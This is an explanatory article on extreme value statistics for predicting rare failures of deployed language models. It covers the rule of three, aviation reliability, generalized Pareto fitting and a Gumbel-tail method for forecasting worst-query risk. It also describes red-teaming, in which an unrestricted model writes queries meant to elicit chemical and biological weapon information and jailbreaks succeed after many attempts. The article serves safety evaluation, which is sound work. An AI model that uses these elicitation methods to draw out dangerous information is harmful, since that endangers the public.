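# Extreme value methods for predicting rare failures of deployed AI systems

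## How can a failure that no test showed be expected after release?

Extreme value methods are statistical techniques that estimate the size or frequency of events worse than any yet observed. Hydrologists use them to set the height of a flood wall from a few decades of river records. More recently, researchers have applied them to predict rare, serious failures of AI systems, which developers test on a limited number of cases and then release into much wider use. For example, a chatbot might refuse nearly every request for help making a toxic gas but comply once in several hundred thousand attempts.

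Before release, a developer runs the system on an evaluation set, a collection of test inputs. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions of queries a day. OpenAI's ChatGPT handled over 2.5 billion prompts a day (Madhyamam, *ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion prompts daily*, citing Axios) when it had about 500 million weekly users. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's products had passed one billion active users, so the daily figure is probably higher now.

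### The arithmetic of scale

Let p be the probability that a single use fails, and suppose that p stays constant and that uses are independent of one another. All n uses go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np),

where the approximation is good for small p. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same formula for flight-control programs. Put p at one in a million and n at one million. Then np equals 1, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The average number of failures is exactly 1, but batches vary: about 37% of them contain no failure and about 26% contain two or more.

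A test of 1,000 queries on this system has a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. When the same system answers 2.5 billion queries a day, it fails about 2,500 times a day, or once every 35 seconds. The test and the deployment differ only in n, the number of queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, that fails thousands of times in an evaluation but works after about a million attempts in the real world.

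The expected number of failures is the number of queries times p, the probability that a query fails, so a difference in p too small for any ordinary test to detect becomes a large difference in the number of failures after release. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

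### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Butler and Finelli treat a conventional program as either right or wrong on each input, so the only randomness is in which inputs the environment supplies. A language model adds a second source of randomness because it usually generates text by sampling each next word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so the same query can get different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the inputs that lead to harm from the outputs a model may give to any one input.

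A query is one input to the model, and a sampled output is one answer the model generates for it. The judge is the classifier or model that labels each output as a failure or not. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the judge labels one sampled output to that query as a failure. Making the judge stricter or looser changes this probability even when the model stays the same.

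Two models with the same overall failure rate can need different kinds of testing. Suppose model A always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any query. If users send a million fresh queries and take one answer to each, either model has a 63% chance of failing at least once. To expose model A, a tester has to find the bad query, after which a single answer is enough. Sampling a harmless query repeatedly will never reveal the failure. Model B is equally likely to fail on any query, so a tester needs a very large number of answers to expose it.

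Real models fall between A and B. A single refusal is weak evidence that a query is safe, since Angell and colleagues found queries that produced harmful answers only after 10,000 or more samples. A benchmark that takes one answer per query mixes the two kinds of rarity and measures neither well.

### Three measures of risk

Each query has its own elicitation probability, so a population of queries has a distribution of these probabilities. Most are usually near zero, and much of the danger lies in the tail, which contains the rare, extreme values. The survival function S(v) gives the probability that a randomly drawn query has an elicitation probability above v. A quantile does the reverse, giving the threshold that corresponds to a chosen fraction of queries. Jones and colleagues write Q(n) for the threshold that only the top 1/n of queries reach, so Q(100) is the 99th percentile and Q(10,000)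 is the 99.99th.

They then define three measures of deployment risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- Behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold, in other words the survival function at that threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behavior. For elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

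A made-up deployment of 1,000 queries shows how they differ.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of each | Chance of at least one failure in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 989 | 0.00001 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% |

The worst-query risk is 0.2. The behavior frequency depends on the threshold. Of 1,000 queries, 11 (1.1%) exceed 0.005, one exceeds 0.1, and none exceeds 0.5. The aggregate risk is 28.4%, and most of it comes from a single query.

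That concentration is common, according to Jones and colleagues, but not guaranteed. Suppose a million queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001. The worst-query risk is then 0.00001, and the behavior frequency is zero at any threshold of practical interest. Yet the expected number of failures, np, is 10, and the aggregate risk is above 99.99%. A developer who looked only for individually dangerous queries would find none, but would almost certainly see the failure after release.

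Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast the worst-query risk among n queries, a natural choice because one query in n should reach or exceed it. But the true maximum is random. By the arithmetic above, n queries have about a 63% chance of including at least one that reaches Q(n), so even a perfectly known quantile will be too low more often than too high.

### What counting failures can prove

Naive sampling, which statisticians call plain Monte Carlo, means running the system as it is and counting failures. If k of m independent test outputs fail, the estimate of p is k/m. The count k has mean mp and, for small p, a standard deviation of about √(mp). Dividing the second by the first gives the typical error relative to the true rate:

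relative error ≈ 1/√(mp).

To measure a one-in-a-million rate to within 10%, a tester needs mp = 100, which means the judge must score 100 million outputs. With a million outputs, the typical error is as large as the rate itself. Each tenfold drop in p requires ten times as many samples for the same relative accuracy.

Often k is zero, and then the estimate k/m is zero too, which is no use to anybody. A tester can still ask how large p could be without making the clean result surprising. The usual convention looks for the value of p at which m clean results in a row would have only a 5% chance:

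(1 − p)^m = 0.05.

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/m = 2.996/m, or about 3/m. This result is called the rule of three. If no failure occurs in m trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/m. The rule is standard in medical statistics. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof of safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff apply it to side effects that were not observed in any trial.

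If an AI system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. A system that fails at that rate produces 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million outputs without a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to real safety benchmarks. A result of no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench is still compatible with a harm rate of 0.57%, and a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts will pass a 313-prompt test without a failure 73% of the time. Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. If the given rate is 1%, 138 prompts without a harmful answer double the odds in favor of the lower rate. With at most 100,000 independent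 trials, no clean result can shift the odds that much once the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Benchmarks of ordinary size therefore provide useful evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can help an operator decide which kind they have. In Kaur's illustrative numbers, an attack procedure succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. When the harm rate in question is one in 1,000, one failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark. However, the test does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, which an operator with billions of queries needs to know.

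The rule of three can also be misused. The number 3/m is an upper bound, and someone who multiplies it by the query volume and plans for 3,000 failures is treating it as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious bounds can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. "It is better to be candid than conservative," they write, and they recommend including whatever else one knows about the system in the calculation. For a new AI model, it is hard to find prior knowledge that deserves much weight.

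### The precedent of life-critical software

Aircraft engineers met the same problem decades ago, and the usual benchmark comes from civil aviation. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour.

The figure comes from fairly rough reasoning by British regulators at the time of Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents as one per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, and divided the result among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions, which gives one failure per billion flight hours for each condition. This target is less excessive than it looks, because fleets are large. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini,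 1993) cites a calculation that a system meeting the target still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies in parallel would need 114 years. A tester who wanted tolerable error rates would need about three failures to distinguish the system from one ten times worse, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

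They then examined two shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one set of experimental data, the logarithm of the failure probability fell roughly in a straight line with each bug removed. When extended, the line reached the required level after 23 bugs. But even if the line stayed straight that far, the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

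The other shortcut was redundancy, which meant having separate teams write three versions of the program and taking the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. This estimate depends on independence, but Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

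If components can't be assumed to fail independently, redundancy adds very little to what clean tests can prove. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, cites a bound on the failure probability of multi-component systems that doesn't assume independence. For two redundant components with 1,000 clean tests each, the bound is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Multiplying the two components' separate bounds, which assumes independence, would give nine in a million.

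Littlewood and Strigini reached the same pessimistic conclusion with Bayesian methods, which start with a prior belief about the failure rate and update it on the evidence. If the observer starts in a state of ignorance, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure will survive a further time t with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). An observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. Similarly, after 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next million uses are all clean is about one in a thousand. A stronger prior belief would raise these probabilities, but in their example of a target a thousand times longer than the test, the observer must be almost convinced before testing that the system will meet the target. They attributed the problem to a shortage of evidence, not to the statistical methods, so better mathematics could not justify the claim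 from the same test record.

Regulators have mostly avoided the difficulty. In its guidance, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and it allows manufacturers to rely on development assurance, a documented discipline for specifying, building and checking a system. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was valid. Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct. In a test of a language model, the judge serves as the oracle.

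Developers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, which nobody could do with a flight computer in 1993. But the volume of use has also grown, and what matters is the ratio of testing to use. To show with 95% confidence that a day's traffic has at most a 5% chance of containing a failure, a developer needs to test roughly sixty days' worth of traffic without a failure, however heavy the traffic is.

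A more promising difference is that a test of a language model can record more than whether it failed. Littlewood and Strigini observed that ordinary software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than because some measurable stress has grown too great. Passing a test therefore doesn't show how close such a program came to failing. A language model's elicitation probability is a continuous quantity, and with extra effort testers can measure it even for a query whose first answer was harmless. Queries with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0000001 may both pass a single test, but the first is riskier, and the pattern among the higher values may help predict values that no test has reached. Butler and Finelli's warning that "extrapolation from feasible amounts of testing is dangerous" still applies, because a statistical model that fits well where there are data may fail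 where there are none.

Three families of methods are meant to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures in tests. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the highest values in the evaluation set and extends it to the far larger number of queries in deployment. Importance sampling draws from an altered system in which the failure is common, then reweights each sample by how likely the original system was to produce it. Splitting divides the path to a rare failure into stages and multiplies the chances of getting from each stage to the next. Each of these chances is large enough to estimate with a modest sample.

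## How does extreme value theory reach beyond the largest observation?

To predict a value larger than any in a sample, a statistician needs a reason to expect the distribution to continue in a particular way beyond the data. Two theorems in extreme value theory provide that reason. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the largest value in a large sample, and the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold. Both cover so many distributions that a user can usually apply them without knowing which distribution produced the data.

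### The largest value in a sample

Suppose that X₁ to Xₙ are independent draws from one distribution, and let F(z) be the probability that a single draw is at most z. The maximum Mₙ is at most z only when every draw is, so

P(Mₙ ≤ z) = F(z)^n.

This formula is exact, but in practice we have to estimate F, and Coles (2001) warns in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* that very small errors in F can become large errors in F^n. Suppose the true chance of exceeding z is one in a million and an analyst estimates it as one in 100,000. The two values of F(z) differ by only 0.000009, but over a million draws, the chance that none exceeds z is 37% with the true value and 0.005% with the estimate.

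The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the shape of F^n itself when n is large. The maximum tends to drift upward as the sample grows, so one first subtracts a constant bₙ and divides by a positive constant aₙ. If some choice of constants makes the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ settle down to a limit that is not concentrated on a single point, that limit must have the form

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

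wherever the square bracket is positive. Here μ sets the location, σ the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ is 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(z − μ)/σ)). Statisticians call this family the generalized extreme value distribution, and it does for maxima what the normal distribution does for averages.

There are so few possible limits because a limit distribution must keep its form when block maxima are combined. If a very large sample is divided into k blocks of n draws each, the overall maximum is the largest of the k block maxima. So if each block maximum follows G, the overall maximum follows G^k. But the overall maximum is also the maximum of one bigger sample, so it must follow G too, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Only the generalized extreme value family has this property.

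The sign of ξ separates three types of tail:

- **Gumbel type, ξ = 0.** The tail falls off roughly exponentially. The simplest example is the exponential distribution, which describes waiting times between random events. Its survival function is e^(−x), so F(z + ln n)^n = (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)). The maximum therefore grows like ln n, from around 7 in a thousand draws to around 14 in a million. The normal distribution also belongs here.
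- **Fréchet type, ξ > 0.** The tail falls off like a power of x, which is much slower. Student's t distribution, familiar from significance tests, has ξ equal to one over its degrees of freedom. The maximum grows like n^ξ, so with ξ = 0.5 a sample a thousand times larger has a maximum about 32 times larger.
- **Weibull type, ξ < 0.** The tail stops at a finite upper limit. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has ξ = −1, and the largest of n draws falls short of 1 by about 1/n on average.

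Some distributions belong to none of these types because no choice of constants gives a limit, so the theorem provides no curve to extend. One example is the number of coin tosses needed to get a head. It takes only whole values, and the chance of needing more than k tosses is always half the chance of needing more than k − 1. The jumps therefore never become small compared with the spread of the maximum, and the maximum's distribution keeps fluctuating as n grows. Another example is a distribution whose tail falls as slowly as 1/ln x, which is too heavy for any rescaling to produce a limit.

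### Excesses over a threshold

The block maxima method divides the data into blocks, such as years, and keeps only the largest value in each, so a year with three severe storms contributes only one. The threshold method instead keeps every observation above some high value u.

By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, if F belongs to one of the three types, then for high enough u

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0,

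or e^(−y/σ) when ξ is 0. The right-hand side is the survival function of the generalized Pareto distribution. Its shape parameter ξ is the same as for the maxima, while its scale σ depends on the threshold. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

The approximation is exact at every threshold for an exponential distribution, since e^(−(u + y))/e^(−u) equals e^(−y). It is also exact for the uniform distribution, with ξ = −1 and σ = 1 − u.

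If excesses over a threshold u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ, then excesses over any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). An analyst can therefore estimate ξ where observations are fairly plentiful and use it where there are none, provided u is high enough for the generalized Pareto distribution to fit the tail.

### Fitting a tail step by step

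Coles works through the method on 48 years of daily rainfall, a total of 17,531 observations.

The analyst first chooses the threshold u. If u is too low, ordinary observations that don't follow the generalized Pareto distribution bias the fit. If it is too high, few excesses remain and the estimates become noisy. To help choose u, the analyst can plot the average excess over u against u. In a generalized Pareto tail with ξ below 1, the average excess is σ/(1 − ξ), and because σ changes linearly with the threshold, the plot should be straight above a suitable u. The rainfall plot was curved below about 30 millimeters, roughly straight from there to 60, and then dropped sharply. Only six days exceeded 60 millimeters, so Coles chose 30, which left 152 excesses.

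The next step is to fit σ and ξ, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. For the rainfall data, this gave σ = 7.44 and ξ = 0.184.

The analyst then compares the fitted distribution with the data, for example by plotting the observed excesses against the model's quantiles. Coles found no real cause for concern in these plots. This check can rule out a model, but it tests the fit only within the range of the data.

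Finally, the analyst computes the level that X exceeds on average once in m observations, which hydrologists call a return level. Let ζ be the share of observations above u. For any x above u,

P(X > x) = ζ[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to 1/m and solving for x gives

x = u + (σ/ξ)[(mζ)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(mζ) when ξ is 0. For a hundred years of daily rainfall, m is 36,500 and ζ is 152/17,531, so the return level comes to 106.3 millimeters.

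The uncertainty is large even when extrapolating to only about twice the length of the record. The usual symmetric 95% interval ran from 65.6 to 147.0 millimeters, but its lower end was implausible because rainfall had already exceeded it six times in 48 years. A better interval, which follows the shape of the likelihood and so need not be symmetric, ran from 81.6 to 185.7 millimeters.

The choice of threshold adds further uncertainty. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 selection procedures and applies most of them to summer rainfall in Padova, Italy. The procedures that fit a generalized Pareto distribution kept from 34 to 663 excesses and gave values of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24. Their estimates of the 100-year level were closer together, from 108 to 125 millimeters. But the Padova record covers 139 summers, so a 100-year level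 is hardly an extrapolation, and disagreements about ξ matter more the further one extrapolates beyond the data.

Belzile and Davison conclude that there is usually no "correct threshold", because most distributions change gradually from their bulk to their tail. Analysts still tend to pick a threshold and then treat it as known, as Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023) point out in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*. The resulting intervals are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the threshold.

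### How much depends on the shape parameter

Suppose an analyst sets u so that 5% of observations exceed it and wants the level that X exceeds once in a million observations. Then ζ is 0.05, m is one million and mζ is 50,000. The level depends heavily on ξ.

| Shape parameter ξ | Once-in-a-million level | Chance that X exceeds u + 10.8σ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | u + 4.4σ | zero |
| −0.1 | u + 6.6σ | zero |
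| 0 | u + 10.8σ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | u + 19.5σ | about 1 in 31,000 |
| 0.2 | u + 38.5σ | about 1 in 6,300 |

The last column is most useful to someone who already knows which level counts as a disaster and wants the probability of reaching it. With ξ = −0.1, the tail ends 10σ above the threshold, so a value 10.8σ above it is impossible, but with ξ = 0.1, a value at least that large occurs about once in 31,000 observations.

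Telling these cases apart takes a lot of data. In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about

(1 + ξ)/√k,

where k is the number of excesses. For Coles's rainfall fit this gives 0.096, close to the 0.101 that he reports. With 100 excesses and a true ξ near 0, the standard error is 0.1, and two standard errors on either side run from −0.2 to 0.2. The once-in-a-million level could then lie anywhere from 4.4σ to 38.5σ above the threshold.

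That range treats σ as known. The estimates of σ and ξ tend to err in opposite directions, and allowing for this narrows the range to roughly 5σ to 31σ, which is still a factor of six. A test set of ordinary size would provide about 100 excesses, since that is 5% of 2,000 observations. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the analyst would need 10,000 excesses, or 200,000 observations at the same ζ. The range would then be 9.7σ to 12.1σ. Sea level forecasters have the same difficulty. KNMI (2023), the Dutch meteorological institute, names errors in the shape estimate as the main source of error in return levels.

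### How large is large enough?

Under both theorems, the approximation becomes exact in the limit as n or u increases, but neither theorem gives a sample size at which it becomes good. For averages, the Berry–Esseen theorem shows that, under broad conditions, the error of the normal approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications) and a few personal scientific achievements* (2024) notes that extreme value theory has no such general guarantee.

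According to *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014), convergence ranges from infinitely fast to logarithmically slow or worse, whichever type the distribution belongs to. The threshold approximation for the exponential distribution, for example, converges immediately. For some distributions of Gumbel type, even a million draws may not be enough, according to *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012).

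The normal distribution is the standard example of slow convergence. In *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) recount Hall's 1979 result that the largest error in the Gumbel approximation to the distribution of the maximum shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln n, and that no choice of the normalizing constants aₙ and bₙ gives a faster rate. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand draws to a million.

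A graph of the logarithm of the survival function shows why. An exponential tail gives a straight line. A normal distribution gives roughly the parabola −x²/2, which keeps getting steeper, so a straight line that matches the data at one point is too shallow further out. An exponential tail fitted to the top 5% of a normal distribution puts the once-in-a-million level at about 6.2 standard deviations above the mean. The true level is 4.75, and a normal variable exceeds 6.2 standard deviations only about once in three billion draws.

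Analysts can approximate normal maxima more accurately by letting ξ vary with n. Fisher and Tippett noticed in 1928 that a distribution with negative ξ describes these maxima better than the Gumbel limit does. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) reports that with a suitable negative ξ for each n, the error shrinks like 1/(ln n)² instead of 1/ln n. Belzile and Davison fitted generalized Pareto distributions to ten million normal excesses and got ξ = −0.117 above the 95th percentile and −0.088 above the 99th, though the limit is 0.

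These fits matched the true quantiles very well down to about the top 1/10,000 of the excesses, but beyond that they were too optimistic. With ξ = −0.117 and σ chosen to match the average excess, the fitted once-in-a-million level is about 4.5 standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds about three times in a million. The estimated probability is therefore too low by a factor of about three, even though there is essentially no sampling error and the normal distribution is well-behaved.

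For a lognormal variable, one whose logarithm is normal, the error goes in the other direction. The limiting ξ is also 0, but Belzile and Davison fitted values from 0.22 to 0.28 with a million excesses, depending on the threshold. When they set ξ to 0 above the 80th percentile, their estimate of the 99.9th percentile was only about half the true value. With the fitted ξ, the estimate was within 3%. Even a proof that a quantity has a Gumbel-type tail would therefore not justify setting ξ to 0 in a sample of ordinary size.

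This matters for language models because Jones and colleagues forecast the models' rare failures with the Gumbel-tail method, which fits a straight line to the log survival function and so assumes that ξ is 0. Coles advises against that assumption for the annual maximum sea levels at Port Pirie, Australia. The estimate of ξ there was −0.05 with a standard error of 0.098, so 0 was plausible, but so were many other values. Assuming 0 gave much narrower intervals for long return periods, but Coles preferred the wider intervals from estimating ξ because they reflected more realistically what the data could support.

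### Independence and stationarity

The formula F(z)^n depends on two assumptions: that the draws are independent, and that they all come from the same distribution.

Independence is the easier assumption to relax. Storms last for days, so one day of extreme rain makes another more likely. Coles gives a theorem that if extreme events far apart in time are nearly independent, the maxima of such a series still have limits in the generalized extreme value family, although with different parameters. But a cluster of extremes carries less information than the same number of separate ones. In Coles's series of 1,303 daily changes in the Dow Jones stock index, the 37 that exceeded the threshold tended to come in bunches. A standard remedy is to keep only the peak of each cluster. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, ignoring such dependence led to large bias in the return levels.

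Stationarity means that the process behaves the same way throughout the record and the forecast period. Analysts can partly achieve this within a record by restricting the data, as Belzile and Davison did when they used only rainfall from July to September because the seasons differ. But the theorems don't show that the future will resemble the past. Coles therefore considers a phrase like "1000-year return level" meaningful only if conditions stay stable. He thinks it is more realistic to describe a level that has a low probability of being exceeded in a given year under current conditions.

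### How far engineers extrapolate

Coles's examples don't extrapolate very far beyond the data. He uses 65 years of sea levels at Port Pirie to estimate a 100-year level of 4.69 meters, with a 95% interval from 4.50 to 5.27.

After the flood of 1953, in which the water reached a height expected perhaps once in 500 years, the Dutch government wanted sea walls with only a 1/10,000 chance of failing each year. De Haan (2012), in *Introduction extreme value theory (EVT)*, introduces the theory through the problem of turning that probability into a wall height. The World Meteorological Organization's *Extreme value analysis* reports that the Netherlands uses return periods of up to 10,000 years to check its sea defenses, and that the United Kingdom uses 1,000 years for flood maps. When a government committee proposed the Dutch standards in 1960, sea-level records covered only about 70 years, so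 the 10,000-year return period was more than 140 times as long as the record.

Extrapolation can also give physically impossible results. When Coles fitted an extreme value distribution to the breaking strengths of 63 glass fibers, the fitted tail extended below zero. He defends the method because engineers have to choose some height for a sea wall, and no more credible way of extrapolating exists. He also concedes that extrapolation relies on "unverifiable assumptions", and that the calculated uncertainty is a lower bound because the calculation assumes the model is correct.

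AI developers would have to extrapolate much further than the Dutch did. A day of 2.5 billion queries is 2.5 million times as large as an evaluation set of 1,000. To match the Dutch ratio, developers would need an evaluation set of about 18 million queries.

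## Can a deployment's riskiest query be forecast from a small test set?

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, tried to forecast how risky a deployment's worst query would be from test sets up to about a thousand times smaller than the deployment. Their Gumbel-tail method scores every test query, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends the line to the size of the deployment. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value.

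### A score for queries that pass

Even when a model refuses every request in an evaluation set, it may still have some chance of complying with each one, called the elicitation probability. If the ten highest probabilities among 1,000 queries range from 0.1% to 1%, their spacing shows how quickly risk rises as queries get rarer.

The probabilities themselves are hard to extrapolate, because they span many orders of magnitude and can't exceed 1. A rising straight line through them would eventually predict an impossible value. Jones and colleagues therefore use the elicitation score

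ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The inner part, −log p, is a positive number that grows as p shrinks. Taking its logarithm spreads these numbers over the whole number line, and the outer minus sign makes a higher score mean a higher risk. Every score converts back to a valid probability through p = e^(−e^(−ψ)), however far the line extends.

| Elicitation probability p | Elicitation score ψ |
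|---|---|
| one in a trillion | −3.32 |
| one in a million | −2.63 |
| 0.1% | −1.93 |
| 1% | −1.53 |
| 10% | −0.83 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 2.25 |

Large relative differences between tiny probabilities produce only small differences in the score. Going from one in a trillion to one in a million adds 0.69 to the score, and so does going from one in a million to one in a thousand. A modest error in a low score can therefore put the probability off by several orders of magnitude.

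### Fitting and extending the line

Let S(ψ) be the survival function of the scores, the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that in the upper tail

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

With 1,000 test queries, the highest score has an estimated survival probability of about 1/1,000, the second highest 2/1,000, and the tenth 10/1,000. Jones and colleagues don't state the exact rule, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred from a graph in the original paper that the i-th highest of m scores gets i/(m + 1). An ordinary least squares regression of log survival on score then gives a and b.

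The score that one query in n exceeds has a survival of 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives −log n = aψ + b, so the forecast is

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The original paper prints b with the opposite sign in its final formula, but the version here follows from the preceding step, and Schwarzer and Niekum use it too.

Suppose a is −2 and one query in 1,000 scores above −1.5, an elicitation probability of about 1.1%. Then −6.91 = 3 + b, so b is −9.91. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51 and the forecast score is 0.80, a probability of about 64%. The model will probably comply with the riskiest query in deployment, even though it nearly always refuses the riskiest one in the test. If a is −4 and the line passes through the same point, b is −12.91, the forecast score is −0.35 and the probability is about 24%.

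The line amounts to a power law in which −log p is proportional to n^(1/a). A hundred times as many queries would divide −log p by 10 if a = −2, taking it from 4.48 to 0.45, but by only 3.2 if a = −4.

The same line also gives the behavior frequency, such as the fraction of queries with an elicitation probability above 50%. A probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, and the line gives the fraction of queries with higher scores. That fraction is about one in 42,000 for a slope of a = −2 and one in 1.7 million for a = −4. So two slopes can give forecasts of worst-query risk that differ by less than a factor of three, but behavior frequencies that differ by a factor of forty.

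Jones and colleagues estimate aggregate risk, the chance that at least one output shows the behavior, by simulating the deployment. They draw n random elicitation probabilities, taking the top 1/m of the distribution from the fitted line and the rest from the m test queries.

Ten scores don't determine the slope very precisely. Suppose the tail really is straight and a is −2. The forecast score then rises with log n at a rate of 1/|a|, and even the most efficient estimate of that rate from ten excesses has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 32%. With the starting point held fixed, an error of that size lowers the 64% forecast to 40% or raises it to 81%.

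### Why expect a straight line?

A straight line means an exponential tail, the Gumbel case (ξ = 0). Jones and colleagues give two arguments for this tail shape in an appendix.

The first is an analogy with the scaling laws of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Researchers have found that the logarithm of the model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power or data increases. The loss is itself the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimization, and adding queries is a bit like adding training steps. This suggests that

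−log(−log of the highest p among n queries) ≈ a′ log n + b′,

for some constants a′ and b′. The left side is the highest elicitation score. A maximum that grows in proportion to log n is what an exponential tail produces.

The other argument is algebraic. A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has the survival function

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)).

For large x, the inner exponential e^(−(x−μ)/β) is small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) ≈ ε for small ε, log S(x) is approximately −x/β + μ/β, a straight line with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β. The appendix extends the result to any distribution whose maxima tend toward a Gumbel distribution.

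Jones and colleagues offer the analogy only as intuition, and it isn't strong evidence, since drawing prompts at random is quite different from training a network. The algebra is correct for a Gumbel distribution, but it doesn't extend to every distribution whose maxima tend toward a Gumbel. Normal maxima do, for example, yet the log survival of a normal distribution keeps getting steeper. The log survival of elicitation scores could therefore bend away from the fitted line even if the scores satisfy the theorem's conditions.

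Jones and colleagues compare their method with a simpler forecast, the log-normal baseline, which assumes such a bend. The baseline treats −log p as lognormal, which makes the scores normal. It then estimates their mean and standard deviation from the whole evaluation set and computes the expected maximum of n draws. Both forecasts are compatible with a Gumbel limit, so the case for the straight line has to come from experiments rather than theory.

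### Requests for dangerous information

The main experiments covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of information. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer, because a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

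Measuring how often a model gives any harmful answer requires sampling many outputs, so in most of the experiments the researchers wrote one harmful sentence per topic and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and gives an exact number even for very small probabilities. In some experiments they instead used the probability of the key word alone, given the query and the beginning of the sentence. These probabilities are higher, but they matter only if an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

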